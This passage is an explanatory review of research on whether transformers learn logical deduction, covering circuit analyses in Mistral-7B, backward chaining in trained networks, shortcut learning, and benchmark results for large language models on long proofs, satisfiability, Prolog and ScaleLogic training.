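Training models on either SimpleLogic or RuleTaker barely improved their performance on the other. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned statistical features of each dataset. The result is evidence against the models having learned a general procedure, but differences in language may also have contributed to the poor transfer. SimpleLogic problems averaged 467 words, compared with 100 for RuleTaker problems.

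The researchers also placed probes at every layer and found that accuracy rose mainly in the top layers, which they interpret as further evidence of dataset-specific features. This argument is weak because the hand-built BERT, which makes no errors on SimpleLogic, does not deliver the answer to the first token until its eighth layer when a true query has depth 6. A probe at that token would therefore also find the answer late. Accuracy also rose in the first layers on SimpleLogic but not on the other datasets, which is stronger evidence. The researchers suggest that a simple clue such as the number of premises could already be read from those layers.

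### The circuits in "A Implies B"

A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, looked for such circuits in language models that solve problems of this form:

- Rules: P or Q implies R. S implies T.
- Facts: P is true. Q is false. S is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of R?

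The answer is a minimal proof: "P is true. P or Q implies R; R True." One chain of reasoning uses a logical operator ("or" here, "and" in other problems), and the other is linear, from S to T. The researchers focused on the first letter of the proof because the model has to find the right rule and the right fact before writing it. If the question is about T instead of R, the first letter changes from P to S. Patching between prompts that differ in this way shows which components' activity depends on the question.

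In Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers found 14 important attention heads and sorted them into four families, with one head belonging to two families. To test whether these 14 heads were sufficient, the researchers let them run normally and fixed all other heads to their activations from the prompt with the other question. A score of 1 means the model prefers the right letter as strongly as it does when no heads are fixed, and −1 means it prefers the other letter just as strongly. With all 14 heads running normally, the score was 0.98. The last column shows how the score changed when the researchers also fixed one of the families.

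| Family | Heads | Layers | Where the heads attend | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 5 | 9–14 | From the queried letter to the rule that concludes it | −1.02 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 13–15 | From the end of the prompt to the queried letter | −0.99 |
| Fact-processing | 3 | 14–16 | From the end of the prompt to the facts | −0.25 |
| Decision | 4 | 17–19 | From the end of the prompt to the letter to write | −0.89 |

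Hong and colleagues used more specific interventions to test the heads' individual roles. An attention head compares a vector at the current position with vectors called keys at earlier positions. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged, and copied the keys in the rules section from the swapped prompt into the original run. Copying the keys of the rule-locating heads increased the model's error most, as expected if these heads find the rule and the copied keys lead them to the wrong one. The researchers also swapped the truth values of P and Q, so that the proof should start with Q, and copied the keys in the facts section. Only the keys of one group of heads in layer 16 had a strong effect, and this group includes two of the fact-processing heads.

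The same four families appeared in two later models from Google. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads achieved a score of 0.94. The researchers analysed Gemma-2-27B less thoroughly, but found additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or".

These circuits work from the question to the rule and then to the facts, whereas forward chaining starts from the facts and doesn't use the question. Mistral chooses one rule and one fact over layers 9 to 19, while the hand-built BERT applies all available rules in a single layer. Since each question requires only one rule, the experiment can't show whether the model would repeat these steps for a longer proof.

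Hong and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on problems with two rules in a row, such as "P implies T" and "T implies S". It got every test problem right, but its steps were harder to separate. At the queried letter, the second layer produces a signal whose sign controls whether the third layer processes the question as one about the linear chain. When the researchers subtracted this signal on 500 problems about the linear chain, the network consistently wrote the correct first letter for the operator chain instead. Adding the signal on problems about the operator chain redirected the third layer's attention as expected, but more than 90% of the resulting answers were wrong for the linear chain, so the signal selects how the network processes a problem without supplying the answer.

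For questions about the linear chain, a probe could identify the correct letter after the second layer in over 97% of cases. For questions about the other chain, the first two layers produced only part of the answer, and the third layer completed it. Every problem contained exactly one chain of each type, so this network may never have learned to follow rules one by one.

### Backward chaining, one step per layer

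One trained network comes close to the hand-built BERT's schedule. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer decoder to write the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The input lists the arrows of a 16-point tree in random order. The right branch at a fork is the one that leads to the leaf, so the network has to do much of the search before it writes the first step. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

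The network works backwards, which is easier because only one arrow leads to each point. The first layer copies the start of each arrow to the position of its end. In each later layer, an attention head finds the arrow that ends at the current point and copies its start. The network climbs one level per layer, up to five.

To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 4 only writes the node three levels above the leaf, its output from another tree with the same node there should work equally well. Such replacements preserved nearly all of the network's performance on paths of up to five steps.

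On longer paths, the network climbs from several points in parallel and merges the pieces. When this isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that checks which children of the current point are leaves. The network therefore uses a genuine algorithm on short paths but guesses on some longer ones.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, confirmed the backward chaining but found a clue in the data. Away from the main path, a child's number was always larger than its parent's. Removing this clue hardly affected a network trained to write paths, which still reached 99.9% accuracy. A network trained only to answer whether the leaf was reachable scored 80% to 90% with the clue and 50% to 60% without it. The researchers suggest that complete paths let the network progress from easy predictions to harder ones. The last points on a path are easy to predict because they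 are close to the leaf, and the network learned those first.

A similar contrast appeared with chains of five rules, each with one condition. A two-layer network that learned to write out the chain used one attention pattern to find a rule's conclusion and another to find the next rule. On average, at least 99% of the relevant attention fell on the correct position. This is forward chaining, but with one step per written rule rather than one per layer. The evidence comes from reading attention and activations, not from interventions.

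A six-layer network trained without written steps only memorized its training examples. A two-layer network had succeeded with answers alone on an earlier version of the data, but Maltoni and Ferrara found none of the search patterns inside it. Further tests showed that it was counting distinct letters, which worked because negative examples always contained one more than positive examples.

Path-finding is also easier to analyse mathematically when the model writes out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to trace a tree from the goal back to the root if it writes out each step.

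### Traces of forward chaining

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes a search for forward chaining in networks that directly answer problems like those in SimpleLogic. The researchers aligned the vectors in intermediate layers with the network's output space, then read from every position which predicates were provable. This probe needs no training, so it can't learn to solve the problem itself. On LP problems up to depth 6, its readings became more accurate as the number of layers increased.

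This is consistent with a network that stores proved predicates throughout the text, as the hand-built BERT does. But the evidence comes only from probing and doesn't establish that each layer performs one round of inference, especially since these networks needed far more than eight layers for problems of depth 6.

Pretrained language models process the parts of a logic problem in an even looser order across their layers. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 11 kinds of Boolean rule. They replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, layer by layer. Replacing the activations for the facts hurt performance most in early layers, for the logical expression in middle layers, and for the question in late layers. The order was the same when the expression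 came before the facts. When questions required two steps, the later processing was spread over more layers, but the study did not identify a separate layer for each step.

In these studies, only the tree-climbing network is shown to take one inference step per layer. It works backwards for at most five steps, and each arrow corresponds to a rule with a single condition. None of the studies shows a trained network applying rules with several conditions at that rate.

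### How far a circuit's explanation reaches

Researchers can only be confident that a circuit explains the inputs they tested it on. Most of the experiments on Mistral used 60 problems, and the score of 0.98 is an average, so the circuit could still fail on individual problems. The sufficiency test also left the feed-forward networks running and took for granted whatever the layers below the ninth had computed. Hong and colleagues call verifying such circuits a major open problem.

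Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts where the model had answered both correctly, so their explanation also doesn't cover what happens when the models fail. About 75% of pairs met this condition for Qwen3-8B when the facts came first, but only 35% did for Mistral-7B. A model with a clearly organised circuit can still be unreliable. Mistral's heads divide neatly into four families, but it got only about 70% of the "or" questions right, while the three-layer transformer, whose steps are intermingled, made no errors.

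Even when researchers have good evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm, it may also use shortcuts, as the tree-climbing network does. On paths of more than five steps, the heads in its last two layers no longer behaved as the backward-chaining account predicts. Researchers therefore know to look for errors on these longer paths, which they could not have learned from the network's average accuracy of 99.7%. To guarantee that the network is correct on every tree, they would still need a proof that covers all inputs, as for the extracted controllers, and accounts for the shortcuts.

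## Testing and further training large language models

Zhang and colleagues knew every problem that BERT had trained on, because they had generated all of them. Outside testers don't know what a large general model trained on, because its developers don't disclose the text. The results of testing it on problems from a different sampler are therefore harder to interpret. A model that does well on both RP and LP problems may have trained on problems like both. If it does worse on LP, testers can't tell how much LP problems differ from its training data.

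Well-known problems are especially unreliable as tests. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles to make the answers obvious. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79% of the original puzzles but only 18% of the easy versions. On a subset of 64, every model did better when the researchers kept the easy version's logic but changed its setting and wording. GPT-4o's score, for instance, rose from 33% to 52%. The models had often answered the easy versions with memorized solutions to the originals.

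Testers therefore generate new problems with a program, compute the answers with a solver and raise the difficulty until models fail. A model is very unlikely to have seen these exact problems before, though it may have trained on many of the same kind. A high score shows that the model can solve problems of this kind and size, but not whether it learned how from a few examples or from millions.

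### Logic tasks from early 2025

Malek and colleagues also generated two kinds of logic problem. In logic evaluation, the model gets a propositional formula and four assignments of true and false, and picks the assignment that makes the formula true. In logic negation, it picks the correct negation of a formula from four options. Guessing scores 25% on both. They varied the depth of the formula (how many operators are nested inside one another), the number of different propositions and the kind of names the propositions had. The table shows accuracy on logic evaluation with eight propositions, in percent.

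| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 98 | 80 | 43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97 | 37 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 38 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75 | 42 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 45 | 35 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The samples were also small, with 20 problems per setting by default. A model that answered seven of 20 correctly (35%) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 15% to 59%, so the differences between models at depth 12 mean little. The drop in o1's score from 98% to 43% is much too large to be due to chance.

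The work these problems take grows much faster than their depth. If every operator joins two parts, a formula of depth 4 can contain up to 16 atomic propositions, counting repeats, while one of depth 12 can contain up to 4,096. Malek and colleagues call the deeper problems more tedious rather than harder, and suggest that small errors accumulate over many steps. They also saw models take shortcuts, such as eliminating options without evaluating the formula.

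Scores also depended on how the propositions were named. On negation problems of depth 12, o1 scored 75% when the names were single letters and 62% when they were random 20-character strings, which models tended to abbreviate and then confuse. DeepSeek R1 scored 15% on negation at depth 4, below guessing, but 82% at depth 12 with the same kind of names. Deeper formulas can't be easier to negate, so the low score probably has nothing to do with logic and may come from the format of the model's answers.

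### Current results on long proofs

A generator's depth label can overstate how much reasoning a problem requires. If we add the rule "if A, then D" to the running example, the two-step proof through C still exists, but D now follows in one step. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, therefore count mandatory steps, which occur in every possible proof under a stated set of inference rules. Problems labelled depth 5 in FLD×2, a widely used collection of generated logic problems, have about two mandatory steps on average.

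They then generated problems in which every planned step is required and asked three models whether a conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them or did neither. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on problems where the conclusion either followed from the premises or contradicted them.

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
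| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors on the 166 longest problems, which together required at least 2,158 steps. If errors on different steps are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, its error rate per step is probably below 0.14%. gpt-oss-120b usually failed by answering "neither". In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the model reported a premise as missing when it was in the text.

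Strong models still fail on much larger problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight models on definite clauses with variables, written in the programming language Prolog. Each predicate had only one rule, so a solver never had to choose between rules. Proving the main query required every rule and fact in the program. Half the queries were provable, so guessing would score 50%.

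GPT-5.5 did best, with accuracy that stayed high up to depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to depth 12 but was close to chance at depth 22, and most of the other models approached chance beyond depth 10. Depth measures only the longest branch of a proof, and these proofs have many branches. The median program had 95 rules at depth 10, 666 at depth 16 and 1,820 at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest programs in about half a second.

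In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report that most of 16 open models were almost perfect on chains of up to 128 rules with one condition each. But the right answer was always "true", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The researchers also tested shorter chains with a premise that contradicted an intermediate step. The models without special training in reasoning almost never gave the expected answer, "indeterminate". This is weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the prompt didn't say how to answer when premises conflict.

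None of these studies tested the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so their results probably understate what models can do now. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes more recent models and reports 74.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 66.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles written by people. But those puzzles include riddles and wordplay, so the scores don't measure deduction alone.

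### Satisfiability is harder

Following rules is often not enough to solve satisfiability problems, and a solver may have to search through cases. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* reports tests of 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 formulas with three variables or negated variables per clause (3-SAT). The models did poorly on formulas with more than 25 variables. This often didn't show in ordinary accuracy scores, because the models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which earns a high score when most of them are. The researchers therefore scored the models on matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

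On formulas with two variables per clause (2-SAT), GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model solved most such pairs, even with more than 50 variables. Computers can solve 2-SAT efficiently by following chains of implications, which may explain the difference from the 3-SAT results.

Models can lean heavily toward answering "satisfiable". *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that, at the highest difficulty tested, Llama3-70B called 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. It was right on only 16% of them, compared with 53% of the satisfiable ones. One working assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but proving that it is unsatisfiable requires ruling out every assignment. Stronger models do much better. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro made no errors up to the sixth difficulty level, while most other models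 failed from the third onward.

### Further training with ScaleLogic

Further training can help a model reason to greater depth. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, studied this with ScaleLogic, a problem generator that separately controls the depth of a proof and the logic it uses. Each problem lists facts, rules and four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows.

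The generator works backwards from each candidate, adding premises until the proof reaches the chosen depth. Every new premise uses a predicate that occurs nowhere else, so each candidate has only one possible proof. The generator then breaks three of the four proofs by removing a fact or rule or, if the logic has negation, by adding or removing a "not". Since all four proofs start out at a similar size, simple counts are of little help in identifying the candidate that can still be proved. The researchers used the solver Z3 to check 1,000 problems from every configuration and found no wrong answers.

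They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and saw no example proofs. For each maximum depth *D*, the researchers counted the training steps *T* until the model reached 90% accuracy on new problems from the same configuration. The results closely followed a power law:

*T* = *a* · *D*^γ

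A larger exponent γ means that extra depth costs more training.

| Logic | What it adds | γ | Training needed when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | Rules with one condition | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| + Conjunction | Rules with several conditions, as in SimpleLogic | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| + Negation | "Not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| + Disjunction | Conclusions with "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
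| + Quantification | Rules that apply to anyone | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

Longer prompts don't explain the differences. Implication-only training up to depth 96 took 80 steps with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, while training on the richest logic up to depth 8 took 98 steps with prompts of 744 tokens. The power law describes only the depths tested, and most of the data come from single training runs.

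The exponent also depended on the mix of problem depths used in training. With conjunction, it was 1.33 when training moved gradually from shallow to deep problems, 1.70 when training used all depths equally, and 2.36 when training used only the deepest. This agrees with the theoretical result of Ran-Milo and colleagues that reinforcement learning needs enough easy examples.

### How far the training transfers

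Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. Training on problems in the richest logic, up to depth 14, raised the average score from 49.4% to 60.1%. Training on implications alone never raised it above 52%. The next table gives scores, in percent, for different ways of training on the same problems, which use the richest logic up to depth 8.

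| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average of eight benchmarks | ZebraLogic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 | 75.1 |
| Reward for the right format only | 37.4 | 49.4 | 62.5 |
| Random rewards | 32.2 | 48.1 | 61.5 |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 | 4.1 |

The model trained to imitate correct proofs did best on ScaleLogic and by far the worst elsewhere. It had apparently learned the format so thoroughly that it lost broader abilities, though a gentler version of this training might have preserved more of them. In-distribution accuracy is again a poor guide to what else a model can do.

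Transfer to greater depths was limited. With the richest logic, accuracy fell close to guessing at about three times the training depth, even for the models trained on the deepest problems. Still, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% at depth 28, twice the maximum training depth of 14 for this logic.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested six much larger models, none of them trained on ScaleLogic, on 30 problems at each depth. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. Only Qwen3.5-397B matched the trained model's score at depth 28, and it has about 100 times as many parameters. But with 30 problems, a score of 40% is only 12 right answers, and the small model had the advantage of training on this exact kind of problem.

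### A missing procedure or an accumulation of slips

A model whose accuracy falls on deeper problems may have no general procedure, only methods that work on short or familiar problems. Or it may have the right procedure but occasionally make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the others, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *r*^*n*. At 99% reliability per step, it gets 30 steps in a row right about 74% of the time.

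| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 128 steps | 1,820 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 28% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 16% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 83% |

The last column corresponds to the median number of rules in the Prolog programs of depth 20. A model could therefore get 99.9% of its steps right and still fail on most provable queries of that size, so low accuracy alone is poor evidence that it lacks a procedure.

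At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell faster on longer problems than it would with a constant error rate per step. It scored 89% on problems with one to three mandatory steps. If a typical problem in this group has two steps, its reliability is about 94% per step. At that rate it would score about 73% on problems with four to seven steps and 56% on those with eight to twelve, but it scored 40% and 13%.

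The models trained in ScaleLogic also lost accuracy with depth faster than a constant error rate per step would explain. If the number of steps grew in proportion to depth and each step remained equally reliable, a model that scored 80% at its greatest training depth would score about 55% at three times that depth. The actual scores were close to 25%.

A model with the right procedure could still lose accuracy this fast if longer texts made each step less reliable. To test the effect of length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models queries of different depths about the same Prolog programs. Queries at depth 0 require no inference, because the model only has to check whether the query is among the facts. Average accuracy on these queries was 99% in very short programs but 86% in programs of about 2,600 tokens. Within these longer programs, accuracy fell further as depth increased,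 to 68% at depth 10.

At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 of 100 queries unprovable, but its published reasoning summaries included the missing fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, they described a provable condition as unprovable. This alone doesn't show that GPT-5.5 lacked a procedure, since a backward search stops as soon as it overlooks one fact.

The length of GPT-5.5's output is stronger evidence against a careful step-by-step search. The model wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, although the limit was 64,000. At depth 20, this leaves at most 11 tokens per rule, hardly enough to copy the rule. GPT-5.5 must have skipped most of the steps or carried them out without writing them down.

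The formula *r*^*n* can also underestimate accuracy, because it assumes that one mistake makes the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check their trained model's traces on problems it answered correctly. The traces averaged 50.5 statements, of which 94.6% followed from the premises. If every statement had to be true, a model with this reliability would solve only about 6% of problems. The trained model answered 88% correctly, so it must have corrected many false statements or not relied on them.

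To distinguish random slips from a missing procedure, researchers would need to vary the number of mandatory steps while keeping the text length and sampler fixed, record the first invalid step in every trace, and run each problem many times. Random slips should occur at a steady rate and in different places on each run, so a majority vote would remove most of them. A model that lacks a procedure should fail repeatedly on the same kinds of problem, and voting wouldn't help. None of these studies combines all three measurements.

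### Direct answers, long reasoning and solvers

The same model can give very different results depending on whether it answers directly, writes out its reasoning or uses a solver. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for an inherently serial task into a few tokens. Adding filler tokens doesn't help either. This fits the earlier finding that open models fell to chance accuracy on some SimpleLogic problems when they answered directly.

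Letting a model write more is not always enough for it to solve a problem. Higher reasoning effort barely helped gpt-oss-120b. On the Prolog problems, the Qwen3.5 models wrote more as depth increased and often reached the 82,000-token limit without answering.

With a solver, the model only has to translate the problem. In the running example, it would give Z3 the facts, the rules and the statement that D is false. Z3 would find that no assignment satisfies all of them, so D follows. If the model instead gave Z3 the statement that F is false, Z3 would find a satisfying assignment, so F doesn't follow.

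A wrong translation can still produce the right answer, just as an invalid step in a written proof can. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, therefore rewarded a model for correct translations as well as correct answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1, so guessing between yes and no scored worse on average than "I don't know". The model earned another point if its formula was logically equivalent to the original. Z3 checked this by searching for an assignment on which the two formulas differ. The training substantially improved the model's use of solvers, including on kinds of puzzle not in its training data.

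Strong models can also write whole sets of rules for a solver. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) reports that programs written by three leading models answered every test question from CLEVR, a dataset about scenes of simple objects. GPT-5's programs answered 98.7%, and gpt-oss-120b's programs never produced an answer.

A solver makes the inference reliable at any depth it can handle, so the remaining errors come from the model's translation. This is often the best arrangement for someone who needs the right answer. But the scores measure how well the model translates, so they are no evidence that the network has learned forward chaining.

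### Whether larger models solve the problem

In his 2023 talk, Van den Broeck asked whether bigger transformers would solve the problem and answered "No, already 99% accurate". He presumably meant that a model with almost no errors on its training distribution has little left to learn from it, however large the model is.

Large language models have nevertheless overcome the failure on problems of roughly SimpleLogic's size. GPT-5 made no errors in the tests reported in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made none on the problems with up to 20 mandatory steps.

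Besides being larger than BERT, these models have trained on far more varied data and can write out their reasoning. When Wang and colleagues changed only the size, the exponent γ for the richest logic in ScaleLogic changed little, from 2.60 with 4 billion parameters to 2.53 with 8 billion. Van den Broeck's doubt therefore remains plausible for models that only grow larger, but it was a poor guide to what large models could achieve with better training and written reasoning.
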